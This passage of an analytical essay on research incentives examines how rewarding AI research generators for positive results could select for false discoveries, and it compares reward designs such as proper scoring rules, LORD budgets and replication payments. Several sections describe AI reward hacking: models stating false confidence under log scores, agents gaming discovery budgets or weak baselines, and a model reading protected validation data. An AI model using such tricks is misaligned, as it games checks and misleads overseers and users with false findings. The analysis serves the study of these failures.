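In the closest experiment, a model was rewarded for correct answers instead of positive ones. In *Fisher-R1*, Miao, Mu and colleagues (2026) trained a language model with 14 billion parameters to test hypotheses. A program generated 8,642 artificial tasks, each with a question, a dataset and a correct p-value, and some of the tasks had no effect to find. The model chose and ran its own analysis, and 90% of the reward depended on how close its p-value was to the correct one. After training, it outperformed GPT-5.4 and other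 strong models on 425 tasks based on real data.

That part of the reward is

*r* = exp(−|*z* − *z*\*|)

where *z* is the reported p-value converted to a score on the normal curve, and *z*\* is the same for the correct p-value, with both capped at 5. Suppose the correct p-value is 0.40. A model that reports 0.40 gets *r* = 1, and one that reports 0.04 gets about 0.30. If the reward were 1 for a significant result and 0 otherwise, the wrong answer would earn 1 and the correct one nothing.

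The table compares the main studies by what a direct test would need.

| Study | Did training change the model? | Could the system influence the test? | Did the researchers know the truth? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Fisher-R1* | Yes, toward correct answers | Yes | Yes |
| *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* | Yes, toward high scores | No, the evaluation was fixed | No |
| He and colleagues | No | Yes | Yes, there was no effect |
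| Miao, Pritchard and Zou | No | Yes | Only for the shuffled data |
| Kirgis and colleagues | No | Yes | No |

Changing the reward in *Fisher-R1* to one for significance would be easy, but it would test only half of the prediction. The training algorithm, a relative of GRPO, compares several attempts at the same task. Each task comes with its own hypothesis and data, so the attempts can differ only in their analysis. The new reward could teach the model to analyze data more loosely, or to detect real effects more often, but not to choose better hypotheses.

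The algorithm also skips any task on which all attempts get the same reward. Among false hypotheses, it would therefore learn only from those where some analyses gave a positive result and others didn't, which are the cases where flexible analysis raises the reward.

In a full test, the generator would choose the hypothesis as well. Researchers could simulate a large set of possible drugs, make 10% of them effective, and provide background information that hints at which ones. The generator would pick a drug, choose an outcome to measure, analyze the simulated data and report a result. The researchers would train separate copies under different conditions:

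| Reward | Who chooses the outcome and analysis? | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Positive result | Generator | *α* rises, and the false discovery rate rises unless *b* rises enough to offset it |
| Positive result | Researchers, in advance | *b* rises and the false discovery rate falls |
| Random | Generator | No consistent change |

In the second condition the test is fixed, and the reward should favor true hypotheses. The third condition would measure how much the generator's habits drift for reasons unrelated to its results.

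Besides tracking the average reward, the researchers would need to pause at intervals and measure *b*, *α* and *W* separately. They could read *b* from the simulation. To estimate *α*, they could give the generator false hypotheses and count how many came out positive. He and colleagues found a rise from 7.5% to 11.1% between first analyses and ten rounds of search. Detecting a rise of that size with 80% power would take about 1,000 false hypotheses at each stage. Each condition would also need several training runs, because chance early in training can determine which habit spreads.

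A useful further experiment would check whether the habits carry over to other work. After training on simulated drugs, the generator could analyze data from another field, such as economics, with no reward and an instruction to be careful. If *α* had risen there too, limiting the reward to one field would not contain the problem.

A simulation is simpler than real science, and a generator might exploit flaws in it that real laboratories don't have. It might also find the hints about effective drugs easier to use than anything in the real literature, which would make *b* rise too readily. The researchers could vary how informative the hints are. With strong hints, the generator might first learn to find true hypotheses, but if the hints were weak, looser tests would be almost the only way to earn more.

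## What happens when papers become cheap and checking stays costly

Even an AI that never makes mistakes can change which research habits succeed, because it reduces the work needed for some parts of research more than others. In Smaldino and McElreath's 2016 model, careless labs publish more because they finish studies sooner and more of their studies come out positive. If AI instantly did the extra work a careful study requires, careless labs would lose their speed advantage but keep the larger advantage from extra positive results.

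AI might also let every lab run ten times as many studies. Careless labs would keep the same relative advantage, but chance would obscure it less. Chance typically shifts a careful lab's output by about a third when the lab publishes 8 papers in its lifetime, but by only about a tenth when it publishes 80. Selection could then act on smaller differences in rigor, although age differences between labs would still add noise.

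Replication would deter carelessness less if labs published ten times as many papers and the number of replications stayed the same. In the comparison of careful labs (*e* = 75) with careless ones (*e* = 15), the two kinds were about equally likely to have the top score when outside labs replicated 14% of papers and each failed replication took 100 points off a lab's score. With ten times as many papers, coverage would fall to 1.4%. A careless lab would still average about two failed replications, but it would publish about 200 papers instead of 20, so it could have one failure and still outscore a careful lab with 80 papers and none. The chance that the top lab of ten is careless would rise from about 50% to nearly 90%, unless the penalty grew with output.

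### How faster work changes what researchers publish

Duede and colleagues model a single researcher deciding how to spend time. They assume that language models save time without adding errors, so any harm must come from the researcher's choices. The mathematics comes from biology, where it describes how long an animal should feed in one place before moving on.

Each project begins with a discovery phase of length *s*, which includes finding a hypothesis, running experiments and looking at early data. The researcher then learns the project's potential value, *v*, and either abandons the project or develops it into a paper. A paper needs a fixed amount of work, *a*, such as making figures and formatting references. The researcher can also spend time *t* on optional refinement, such as follow-up experiments or ruling out other explanations. The reward is *v* · *z*(*t*), where *z* is the share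 of the potential value that the paper achieves. Refinement raises *z* toward 1 with diminishing returns.

The researcher wants the highest possible reward per unit of time over many projects, λ. An hour spent on one paper therefore costs λ, the reward that an average hour brings. For each project, the best *t* is the one that maximizes

*v* · *z*(*t*) − λ(*a* + *t*)

If even the best *t* gives a negative result, the researcher abandons the project. Otherwise, they refine it until another hour would add less than λ.

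Faster work in any phase raises λ, but the other effects depend on the phase. When discovery gets faster, starting again takes less time, so researchers become choosier about which projects to pursue. They also refine each paper less because their time is worth more elsewhere. When required work gets faster, they again refine less, but they become less choosy because weak projects now take less time to publish. Faster refinement makes papers more thorough because each hour achieves more, which outweighs the rise in λ. It can make researchers more or less choosy.

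The table applies these equations to an invented example. Discovery takes four weeks, required work takes two, and four weeks of refinement bring a paper to 63% of its potential value (*z* = 1 − e<sup>−*t*/4</sup>). Project values are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

| Change | Projects developed into papers | Share of potential value achieved when *v* = 0.8 | Papers per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65% | 81% | 3.7 |
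| Discovery twice as fast | 54% | 75% | 4.8 |
| Required work twice as fast | 70% | 80% | 4.3 |
| Refinement twice as fast | 70% | 88% | 4.5 |

Output rises with every change, including the one that makes papers more thorough. More papers are therefore not in themselves evidence of lower rigor.

Duede and colleagues conclude that language models will push researchers to do more work less well. That seems too strong, because it holds only if AI speeds up discovery and required work more than refinement. If all three phases became twice as fast, the equations would give the same choices, and the researcher would publish twice as many papers of the same quality. A larger speedup in discovery and required work is plausible for a tool that mostly helps with writing, but less so for one that can run follow-up analyses overnight.

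Duede and colleagues' model has no false positives, so its thoroughness also differs from rigor in the 2016 model. A researcher who cuts refinement might skip a check that would have exposed a false finding, or might only polish the prose less. However, thoroughness could fall much faster than selection among labs would lower rigor. Researchers in Duede and colleagues' model respond to the value of their own time, so they could change their habits within a year or two, without waiting for careless labs to train successors.

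### Why readers might fall back on reputation

*AI-Augmented Research* (Kuhle, 2026) models readers who can ignore a paper, check it, or trust it without checking. An author's reputation, ρ, is the probability that one of their papers is correct. A reader gains *G* from using a correct result and loses *L* from using a wrong one. Ignoring a paper is worth nothing, trusting it is worth ρ*G* − (1 − ρ)*L*, and checking it is worth ρ*G* − *k*, where *k* is the value of the attention a check requires.

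Checking is better than ignoring if ρ*G* is at least *k*, and better than trusting if (1 − ρ)*L* is at least *k*. Readers therefore check authors whose reputation ρ is between *k*/*G* and 1 − *k*/*L*, ignore those below that range, and trust those above it.

When writing takes less effort, authors write more, but readers have no more attention to give. There are more papers for each available check, so *k* rises and the range narrows from both sides. The number of papers checked stays the same while the total keeps growing, so the share checked approaches zero. Eventually, readers trust every author whose reputation is above *L*/(*G* + *L*) and ignore everyone else.

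The next table uses the settings from Kuhle's example, with *G* = 1, *L* = 2 and reputations spread evenly from 0 to 1. A writing cost of 1 is the lowest at which readers can check everything. The figures follow from Kuhle's equations.

| Cost of writing | Reputations that readers check | Share of papers checked | Share of papers used that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | All | 100% | 0% |
| 1/2 | 35% to 82% | 52% | 4% |
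| 1/10 | 61% to 70% | 11% | 13% |
| 1/100 | 66% to 67% | 1% | 16% |

Readers end up relying on more false findings, even though no author has become less careful. They also stop reading unknown authors, so they miss the correct papers those authors write.

The result reverses if the effort needed to check a paper falls faster than the effort needed to write one, because only the ratio of the two matters. Starting from the second row, suppose AI halved the effort of writing again but cut the attention needed for each check by three quarters. Readers could then check every paper. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 230 publications and institutional records, suggests that this has not happened yet. It concludes that AI can rapidly scale up the writing of both papers and reviews, while validating the evidence still takes a lot of effort.

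Kuhle also considers readers who ask an AI to summarize the majority view in the literature. If many papers repeat the same AI's answer, they share its mistakes. Suppose independent papers are right 80% of the time. When the AI is wrong, the majority view is still right as long as fewer than 37.5% of papers repeat the AI's answer. If an AI reviewer also rejects half the papers that disagree with that answer, the limit falls to about 17%. So making checking easier helps much less if the system that checks papers makes the same errors as the system that wrote them.

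The weakest assumption in Kuhle's model is probably that reputations never change. Real researchers earn a reputation partly because others check their work. If readers stopped checking established authors, those authors could become careless without anyone noticing, and the careless ones would publish more. Kuhle's model leaves this out, but combining it with the 2016 model suggests that readers could keep trusting authors for their past rigor after those authors had stopped being rigorous.

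There is good evidence that an author's reputation influences reviewers. Kuhle cites an experiment by Huber and colleagues in which referees judged the same paper with different names on it or none. When the sole name was a Nobel laureate's, 23% wanted to reject it, compared with 48% when it carried no name and 65% when the sole name was a junior co-author's. The experiment doesn't show that reviewers rely on reputation more when papers take less work to write.

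### Researchers who use AI publish more

Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, studied 2.1 million preprints, which are papers posted online, usually before peer review. They used the wording of abstracts to estimate when each author first wrote with a language model, then compared changes in these authors' output with changes among similar authors who showed no sign of using one. Adoption was associated with 36% more papers on arXiv (mainly physics, mathematics and computer science), 53% more on bioRxiv (biology) and 60% more on SSRN (social science and law).

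These figures may overstate the effect of language models. Researchers with several papers to finish have more reason to try a language model, and each extra paper gives the method another chance to detect that they used one. But the data end in June 2024, before models could do much of the research themselves, so current models could have a far larger effect.

Authors with Asian names at Asian institutions gained the most, 43% to 89% depending on the archive, compared with 24% to 46% for authors with Caucasian names in English-speaking countries. This suggests that much of the increase came from making it easier to write in a second language. In Duede and colleagues' terms, such writing is required work, so when it gets easier we would expect researchers to publish some projects they would once have dropped and to refine papers slightly less. But researchers who spend less time struggling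 with English could also publish more without doing any experiment less carefully, and we can't tell from the number of preprints which happened.

Kusumegi and colleagues also found that, among preprints with no sign of AI use, those with more complex writing were more likely to appear later in a peer-reviewed journal or conference. The opposite was true among preprints with signs of AI use. The same reversal appeared in reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to a machine learning conference. The comparison shows that polished writing has become a poor guide to quality, but not that AI-assisted papers are worse on average. Kusumegi and colleagues suspect that editors will rely more on an author's status and institution, as Kuhle's model also predicts.

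### Formulaic papers from public health data

Stronger evidence of falling standards comes from papers that reuse public data. The National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey (NHANES) combines interviews, physical examinations and laboratory tests of people in the United States. Its most recent release has over 700 variables, and anyone can use free software to download them and look for a link between two of them within minutes.

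*Explosion of formulaic research articles, including inappropriate study designs and false discoveries* (Suchak, Aliu and colleagues, 2025) found 341 papers that each linked one factor in NHANES to one health condition. An average of four appeared each year from 2014 to 2021, followed by 33 in 2022, 82 in 2023 and 190 in 2024 by early October.

Depression was the most common condition, with 28 papers, each reporting a significant link to something such as blood pressure or vitamin C. When Suchak and colleagues treated the 28 results as a single set and applied a standard correction for multiple testing, only 13 stayed significant. Losing significance doesn't prove a link is false, but the correction was lenient in one respect, because it could not include links that researchers tested and never published.

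The p-values also suggest a problem. Of the 28, 13 (46%) were between 0.01 and 0.05, compared with the roughly 26% expected if every link were real and every test had 80% power. Some researchers used only part of the available data without explaining why. Of 14 papers on one measure of inflammation, only four used all the years they could have, and choosing which years to include is an easy way to turn a null result into a positive one.

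Many papers did not test a new link. In *Dramatic increases in redundant publications in the Generative AI era*, Maupin, Suchak and colleagues (2025) counted NHANES papers that studied the same factor and the same condition as another paper, with only minor differences such as the years covered. They found 12 in 2022 and 198 in 2024, while the total number of NHANES papers only doubled. Such papers add little independent evidence because they mostly reuse the same people's data, though they can look like successful replications. Three of them linked low vitamin D to depression. The link disappeared in a more careful analysis that adjusted for diet and access to food, but that analysis had two citations, while the three simpler papers had 30 in total.

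The growth goes beyond NHANES, though it is uneven. In *Quantifying new threats to health and biomedical literature integrity*, Spick, Onoja and colleagues (2026) examined 36 health and biomedical data sources and found nine whose publication counts had risen well above earlier trends. Papers using these nine rose from 7,655 in 2022 to 23,005 in 2025, about 11,600 more than the trend predicted. Over the same period, papers mentioning genomics grew only 1.4-fold, so general growth in research can't explain the surge. Genomics researchers had adopted much stricter significance thresholds years earlier, after the field produced many unreliable findings. The 11,600 extra papers are not all bad, however. Cunha, de Bruijn and colleagues (2025) argue in *Setting the standard for high-quality studies using open health datasets* that a well-designed study of open data can be valuable.

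None of these studies measured how many of the papers' authors used AI. The researchers infer AI use from the timing and from the repetitive titles and methods. They also suspect paper mills, businesses that mass-produce papers and sell authorship. Paper mills act deliberately, so their success differs from the natural selection of methods, which doesn't require anyone to intend it. But a researcher who wins a job with formulaic papers may train students, and the habit could then spread by selection among people who see nothing wrong with it.

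Some publishers have stopped judging these papers one at a time. *Epidemiological Alchemy in the AI Era Comes Under Close Scrutiny* (Ide and Nakayama, 2026) reports that PLOS and Frontiers announced they would no longer consider studies based on NHANES alone. This policy resembles the decision to ignore a paper in Kuhle's model, except that it depends on the dataset instead of the author's reputation. It saves reviewers' time but also excludes careful studies.

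Barnett and Spick (2026), in *Research integrity is locked into an arms race with agentic AI slop*, report that AI agents can now produce a plausible new paper in 30 minutes, without a person choosing the hypothesis. They want researchers to register a plan before getting access to open data, but warn that fraudsters could register thousands of plans. They note that countermeasures take up honest researchers' time. If careful researchers have to spend hours proving their work is genuine while AI produces the same paperwork for careless ones, the countermeasures could increase the speed advantage of careless work.

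### A limit on submissions

Submissions to the preprint server arXiv have outgrown the capacity of the people who screen them. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) reports that arXiv received 9,869 papers in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. Monthly submissions doubled in eight years, then nearly doubled again in two. Larger teams of authors can lengthen each researcher's publication list, but they can't explain this growth, because arXiv's totals count each paper once.

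Volunteers screen the papers submitted to arXiv, and the September 2026 submissions led to almost 9,000 support requests for the volunteers and staff. On October 1, arXiv limited each person to two submissions a month and three under consideration at any time. Boboris describes the limit as a stopgap while arXiv improves its procedures. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, said publicly that a small proportion of authors were submitting many low-quality papers. Gault (2026) reports him saying that these submissions can delay good papers by days or weeks.

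The moderators' complaints are better evidence about quality than the totals are. The moderators report more papers of narrow scope and more studies that researchers have split into several papers. Splitting a study leaves less in each paper but doesn't necessarily make the findings less likely to be true.

Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) reported a record 42,152 submissions in October, the first month of the limit. One month is too short to judge the policy, which affects only people who would have submitted more than two papers. Large collaborations can also avoid the limit by taking turns submitting, because it applies to the person who submits a paper and not to its other authors, as the blogger telescoper (2026) pointed out.

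Avasthi (2026) objects that arXiv is fitting the pace of science to the time its moderators have. Researchers who use AI and automated laboratories may have more than two good results a month, and the limit treats them like people who submit filler. The objection is fair, but Kuhle's model suggests that the alternative could be worse for newcomers. An equal limit at least does not depend on reputation, unlike another recent arXiv rule. Since January 2026, new authors have needed an endorsement from an established author, where an academic email address used to be enough.

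Testing can also fall behind inside a lab, before anyone writes a paper. If AI reduces the work of generating ideas more than the work of testing them, labs will build up a backlog of untested hypotheses. The effect on false findings would then depend on which hypotheses scientists test first. If they start with the most plausible ones, the base rate *b* will rise and a smaller share of their positive results will be false. But if they start with whatever is quickest to test or most likely to give a publishable result, they may favor hypotheses they can test only loosely, which would raise *α* instead.

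## Which rewards would stop selecting for false positives

Hiring practices change slowly, so Smaldino and colleagues used their 2019 model to look for faster reforms. They kept the hiring rule, under which the labs with the most papers train the next generation, and tested three changes that journals and funders could make: publishing null results, improving peer review and awarding grants differently.

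The simulated field has 100 labs, with *b* = 0.1 and *W* = 0.8. Each lab inherits its false positive rate, *α*, directly from its parent, and *α* starts at 0.05. Rigor takes no extra time, which makes the reforms look somewhat better than they would in the 2016 model. Each study costs one unit of money. A new lab starts with ten units and must win grants to continue once they are spent. At every step, ten randomly chosen labs apply for a single grant.

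### Null results and peer review

Journals in the model accept every positive result and a share *p* of null results. Reviewers then block a share *r* of the results that are wrong, including null results for true hypotheses. When a lab tests a false hypothesis and gets a positive result instead of a null one, it gains 1 − *r* papers on average and loses *p*. Under these rules, each unit of *α* therefore adds

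(1 − *b*)(1 − *r* − *p*)

papers per study. A higher *α* brings more papers until *p* and *r* add up to 1. The table applies the formula. Its last column assumes that selection pushes *α* all the way to 1 or to 0.

| Null results published, *p* | Wrong results blocked, *r* | Change in papers per 1,000 studies if *α* rises by one percentage point | Share of published results that are eventually wrong |
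|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | +9 | 92% |
| 0.5 | 0 | +4.5 | 92% |
| 0 | 0.5 | +4.5 | 85% |
| 0 | 0.9 | +0.9 | 53% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | No fixed end point |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | −1.8 | 1% |

This explains why either reform alone had to be almost perfect to help much in the simulations. The two together worked at lower but still high levels.

The fourth row shows an outcome that worried Smaldino and colleagues. Reviewers who block 90% of errors make the literature much more accurate, but labs still gain from raising *α*, so they become as careless as they would without reviewers. Smaldino and colleagues warn that if something disrupted the institutions doing the filtering, the field could quickly go back to publishing poor work at a high rate.

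### Funding rigorous labs

Awarding grants to the labs with the most papers made the decline worse. A pure lottery slowed the decline but led to the same result, because it didn't counter the pressure from hiring. Giving each grant to the applicant with the lowest false-positive rate (*α*) kept false positives low in both the labs and the literature, provided the grants were small.

Grant size determines how often a lab must apply for funding. A lab with a ten-unit grant needs another after ten studies, so a careless lab soon runs out of money. The largest grants in the simulations were 85 units. Together with the starting money, one of these pays for 95 studies, about as many as a lab runs in its lifetime. A careless lab that wins one by luck can then publish more than its careful rivals for the rest of its existence. When grants were large, funding rigor worked only if journals also published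 some null results or reviewers caught some errors.

Real funders can't observe *α*, so Smaldino and colleagues also tried less demanding rules. When grants were small, giving even a small share of them, such as 20%, to the most rigorous applicants and the rest by lottery helped a lot. Another rule was a lottery that excluded labs with an *α* above some limit. They report that a limit of 30% would in many cases reduce the false discovery rate by 60%, compared with a pure lottery or funding based on publications.

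The false discovery rate in that figure is the share of all published results that are wrong, including null results. If journals published no null results and reviewers caught nothing, 77% of the results published by labs at the 30% limit would still be false, compared with 92% under a pure lottery. The larger reduction therefore probably depends on the other reforms. With *p* and *r* both at 0.4, the model's equations give 33% wrong results for labs at the limit and 87% under a pure lottery, a reduction of 62%. But much of that improvement comes from correct null results, and 67% of the published positive results would still be false.

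A funder would also have to judge rigor from visible signs, such as open data or a registered plan. Smaldino and colleagues acknowledge that labs could adopt these signs without becoming more careful. If they did, funding would select for the signs, much as hiring now selects for publications.

### Screening an AI system's output

The same distinction between filtering results and changing incentives applies to an idea generator. Suppose training on positive results has produced a generator with *α* = 0.67, and the developer adds a screen that removes 90% of false positives and no true ones. With *b* = 0.1 and *W* = 0.8, the share of false findings that users see falls from 88% to 43%. But the screen doesn't change the generator, so the old rate returns if someone uses the generator without the screen, or in a field where the screen works badly.

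The developer could instead apply the screen before giving the reward, so that a blocked result earns nothing. A false positive would then earn 0.1 on average instead of 1, which is still more than a null result earns. The generator might also learn which kinds of false positive get past the screen, and the screen would then catch fewer of them as training continued.

### Paying for null results

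Suppose a generator earns 1 for a positive result and *p* for a null result. Its average reward is

*p* + (1 − *p*) · Pr(+)

where Pr(+) is again the share of positive results. Paying for null results multiplies every gain by 1 − *p*, including the gain from finding true hypotheses. It therefore doesn't change which of two strategies pays better. In the earlier example under the replicator equation, careless ideas grew from 1% to 50% of the total in 8.3 units of time. If null results earned 0.9, this would take 83 units, but careless ideas would still take over.

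With GRPO, a partial reward for null results wouldn't slow selection for false positives, because GRPO divides the differences between rewards by their standard deviation, which would shrink by the same factor. The partial reward would matter if there were a third outcome, such as code that fails to run and earns 0, because training would then more strongly favor finishing tests that are likely to give a null result.

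When *p* = 1, the incentive to produce false positives disappears, but so does the incentive to find true hypotheses. Every completed test earns the same reward, so the generator gains nothing by proposing a promising drug instead of a random one. If it also had to pay for its experiments, it would do best by proposing the cheapest ones.

*Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* proposes a market that pays for null results according to how useful they are to others. Laboratories would register failed experiments, and an AI agent planning something similar would pay to see the details. One difficulty is that a buyer can't judge the information without seeing it, but has no need to pay afterwards. If a laboratory advertises that a molecule failed as a catalyst, it has already given away the main result. The paper proposes letting agents check for overlap with earlier work without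 seeing the outcome.

Paying for null results could also encourage "data farming", in which someone runs many pointless experiments to collect fees. The proposal would require sellers to pay a deposit, which they would lose if an audit found they had farmed or falsified results. One drawback, noted in the proposal, is that deposits favor rich institutions.

*Dead Science Walking* suggests databases of null results that AI systems can read, with details such as the hypothesis, protocol and effect size. These would give a generator more information without changing what it is rewarded for. The information could raise *b* by steering the generator away from ideas that have already failed, but some of those ideas may have failed only because of a poor test.

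### Paying for accurate predictions

A reward can also depend on how well the generator predicts results. The generator states a probability, *q*, that a test will support its hypothesis. Someone else then runs the test, and the outcome, *a*, is 1 for a positive result and 0 for a null one. The Brier score is a penalty of (*q* − *a*)². If the real chance of a positive result is *π*, the average penalty is

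(*q* − *π*)² + *π*(1 − *π*)

The first term is zero only when *q* = *π*, so the generator scores best by reporting its actual probability estimate. Statisticians call a rule with this property a proper scoring rule, and *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) describes several that can serve as rewards for language models. The test has to be independent of the generator, because a generator that ran its own tests could make them all positive, report a probability of 1 each time and never be penalized.

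The second term is 0.25 when a hypothesis's two outcomes are equally likely and about 0.01 when one outcome is 99% certain, so a generator that picks its own hypotheses can reduce its penalty by choosing ones whose outcome is already obvious.

Adding a reward for being right doesn't solve this. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) explains that rewarding only correct answers encourages a model to guess when it is unsure. One alternative gives 1 for a correct answer and subtracts the Brier penalty. When someone else sets the question, the model then scores highest by giving its most likely answer and stating its real confidence. But the average reward for a hypothesis with probability *π* is *π*², so a generator that chooses its own questions would still score highest by choosing the safest true statement.

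*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) warns against replacing the Brier score with the logarithmic score, another proper rule, because the logarithmic penalty has no upper limit. A model could then gain by giving a deliberately wrong answer and stating almost no confidence in it. If correctness and the logarithmic penalty had equal weight, this would raise the expected reward whenever the model's best answer had less than about a 65% chance of being right. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) studies a broader family of combined rewards and demonstrates "confidence reward hacking" on practical datasets.

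A better reward for research might be based on improvement over an independent forecast. If the forecaster gives a probability of *q*₀ and the generator's reward is the forecaster's Brier penalty minus its own, an honest generator earns (*q*₀ − *π*)² on average. The table compares the three rewards for a generator that knows the real probabilities.

| Hypothesis | Forecast *q*₀ | Real probability *π* | Brier penalty only | Correctness minus Brier penalty | Improvement on the forecast |
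|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-known truth | 0.99 | 0.99 | −0.01 | 0.98 | 0 |
| Coin flip for everyone | 0.50 | 0.50 | −0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Promising idea that others doubt | 0.20 | 0.60 | −0.24 | 0.36 | 0.16 |
| Popular idea that is probably wrong | 0.80 | 0.30 | −0.21 | 0.09 | 0.25 |

Only the last reward favors the two hypotheses about which the generator knows something that others don't. It also rewards a well-founded prediction that a popular idea will fail, so null results can be valuable without a separate reward. But it doesn't measure importance, so the generator could look for obscure questions that the forecaster predicts poorly and answer them correctly, with little benefit to anyone.

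### Limits on false discoveries enforced in software

An alternative is to leave the reward alone and make false positives harder to report. Sargsyan (2025), in *Structural Enforcement of Statistical Rigor in AI-Driven Discovery*, built software that does this with LORD, a statistical method that treats tolerance for false positives as a budget. Each test uses up some of the budget, each discovery adds some back, and the state of the budget determines how small a p-value must be to count. The software prevents an AI system from testing a hypothesis without updating the budget. In one illustration with five hypotheses, the second has a p-value of 0.048, which is below the usual threshold of 0.05 but above the threshold of 0.0025 set by the budget.

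Sargsyan simulated 2,000 hypotheses, 10% of them true. Testing each one at the usual threshold found 64% of the true effects, but 41% of the discoveries were false. LORD reduced the false share to 1.1% but found only 29% of the true effects. It removed nearly all of the about 90 false discoveries, along with 70 of the 128 true ones.

The budget protects against false discoveries only if the p-values are valid. In a case study on improving a wine classifier, a flawed test produced three discoveries that passed even LORD's strict thresholds, while a valid test of the same five ideas produced none. The software therefore runs a fixed test itself and doesn't let the AI system choose one.

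Sargsyan also checked whether an AI system could cheat by reading the validation data. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote programs under a prompt that rewarded only validation accuracy and told it to load any validation data it could find. Every working program read the data when only instructions protected it, and none could when the operating system hid the file. This is strong evidence for isolating the data instead of asking a model not to read it, although the main software does not yet use the isolation component.

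Sargsyan acknowledges that an AI system could still cheat by comparing its idea with a deliberately weak baseline, so that almost anything would look like an improvement. An agent could also exploit the budget, because easy discoveries add to the budget for later tests. If it reported 95 obvious effects and five false but exciting ones, its false discovery rate would be only 5%. If a developer rewarded discoveries under this system, training could favor both tricks.

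### Experiments designed to refute a claim

*Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments* (Fa and Culjak, 2026) proposes that anyone who uses an AI agent to analyze existing data should also use it to try to refute the result. The agent would look for other explanations and run the checks most likely to disprove the claim. Journals would ask for a runnable package so that reviewers' agents could try to refute the result too. Researchers used to skip such checks because they took too long, but agents speed up the checks as well as the analysis.

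Fa and Culjak demonstrated the problem but did not test this standard. They had two agents analyze the same NHANES data on vitamin D and depression, one looking for a link and the other for no link. The first reported that people with more vitamin D had slightly fewer symptoms (*p* = 0.0006), and the second found no link (*p* = 0.855).

The two results conflict less than they seem to. The first agent estimated that symptoms were 0.045 points lower for every 10 units of vitamin D. In the same units, the second agent's confidence interval runs from 0.050 points lower to 0.060 points higher, which includes the first agent's estimate. The second agent chose an analysis that was too imprecise to detect the link, so it didn't refute it.

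Both critics and the agents whose claims they test could game the standard. Critics rewarded for every claim they refute can use imprecise analyses to "refute" true findings. An agent that chooses the tests of its own claim can pick ones that are unlikely to refute it. A fair arrangement would require critics to show that their test could have detected the effect if it were real.

Fa and Culjak cite POPPER, an AI system that tries to refute a hypothesis through a sequence of tests while limiting the overall false positive rate. It performed about as well as bioinformaticians with PhD-level training and took much less time. But it analyzes only existing databases, so it can't rule out flaws in data collection. Fa and Culjak therefore want agents to design new physical experiments as well.

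### Payment after independent replication

*Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* proposes holding back part of the payment for a discovery until it replicates. Nobody has tried this, but its effect on incentives is easy to calculate. Suppose a discovery earns 1 in total and the replicating laboratory has *W* = 0.8 and *α* = 0.05. If the market holds back half, a false finding earns 0.525 on average and a true one earns 0.9. If it holds back everything, a false finding earns 0.05 on average and a true one earns 0.8.

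Withholding only part of the payment therefore leaves a strong incentive to produce false findings. Even when the market withholds all of it, a false finding earns slightly more than a null result. A deposit of 0.1, lost if the replication fails, would make false findings unprofitable and barely affect true ones. A small deposit is enough because the market checks every discovery before paying for it in full, whereas only a tiny share of findings in the 2016 model were tested by replication.

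Checking every discovery takes less work than it may seem, because null results don't need replication. A careful generator with *α* = 0.05 gets positive results from 12.5% of its tests, so replicating those results would add one study for every eight tests. But in medicine or agriculture, even one replication can take years. A developer could hardly train a generator while waiting that long for each reward.

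The proposal would assign checkers at random and hide the discoverer's identity to stop the agents that make discoveries from colluding with those that check them. Agents caught cheating would lose their reputation and their deposit. Payment would also depend on an honest report from the laboratory. Instruments could sign their measurements cryptographically, but a signature would not show that the sample was what the laboratory said it was.

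### Hullman's objection to quality filters

Rewarding replication assumes that replication separates good research from bad, which Hullman (2026) disputes in *Stop Treating Metascientific Heuristics as Quality Filters in AI Review*. Hullman accepts automated checks for basic integrity, such as whether the citations are real or the code produces the reported numbers. A paper that fails these checks has a clear problem. But Hullman objects to treating replicability, preregistration or similar signs as measures of scientific value, and to using them to rank or reject papers.

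A real effect can fail to replicate because the study was too small or the original claim too broad, and a false one can replicate reliably if every study shares the same flaw, such as a biased measurement or a leak of test data. Colquhoun's drug example has 80 true and 45 false positive results. One independent replication of each would leave 64 true and about two false, so 3% of the replicated findings would be false. If half of the false results came from a flaw that every replication repeated, about 24 would survive, and 27% of the replicated findings would be false. A generator rewarded only after replication could learn to find these flaws. Replications that use different methods would help, because they are less likely to share a flaw.

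Hullman also calculates how much a replication result helps a reviewer with two tasks, using a model fitted to 100 psychology studies. The first is to flag studies whose effect is too weak, relative to the noise, to give 80% power. A reviewer who flagged every study would be right 79% of the time, and knowing the replication result raises this to 86%. The second is to flag studies that have the direction of the effect wrong. A reviewer who never flagged anything would be right 78% of the time, and the replication result doesn't improve this, because even after a failed replication the original direction is more likely right than wrong. The lack of improvement depends partly on treating both kinds of mistake as equally bad, so a reviewer who considered missing a wrong direction much worse than flagging a study unnecessarily might still use the replication result.

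Hullman argues that choosing an analysis after seeing the data is not always a mistake. The reported error rate has to account for the whole procedure, and statisticians have several ways to do this. Requiring preregistration would penalize exploratory work and favor questions that are easy to specify. The experiment by He and colleagues is still good evidence that committing to an analysis in advance reduces false positives when AI agents search for an answer, though this does not ensure that the question is worth asking.

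Hullman thinks any automated reviewer can be gamed, because researchers will put more effort into whatever it measures. Hullman's remedy is to state what each signal is supposed to show, which decision it should inform, when it will mislead and how researchers might adapt to it. This is sensible advice for reward designers too, though it identifies weaknesses without removing them.

### Rewarding groups

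Another approach is to change who receives the reward. *Shifting the Level of Selection in Science* (Tiokhin, Panchanathan and colleagues, 2023) argues that rewards for individuals don't account for how they affect others. It compares this to breeding hens, where the best layers are often the most aggressive, so breeding from them can lower total production. When breeders selected whole coops, deaths fell from 68% to 9% within a few generations, and egg production rose from 91 to 237.

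The Price equation divides the change in a trait's average value, *z̄*, into selection between groups and selection within them:

*w̄*Δ*z̄* = Var(*z*<sub>g</sub>)*β*(*w*<sub>g</sub>, *z*<sub>g</sub>) + E[Var(*z*<sub>ig</sub>)*β*(*w*<sub>ig</sub>, *z*<sub>ig</sub>)]
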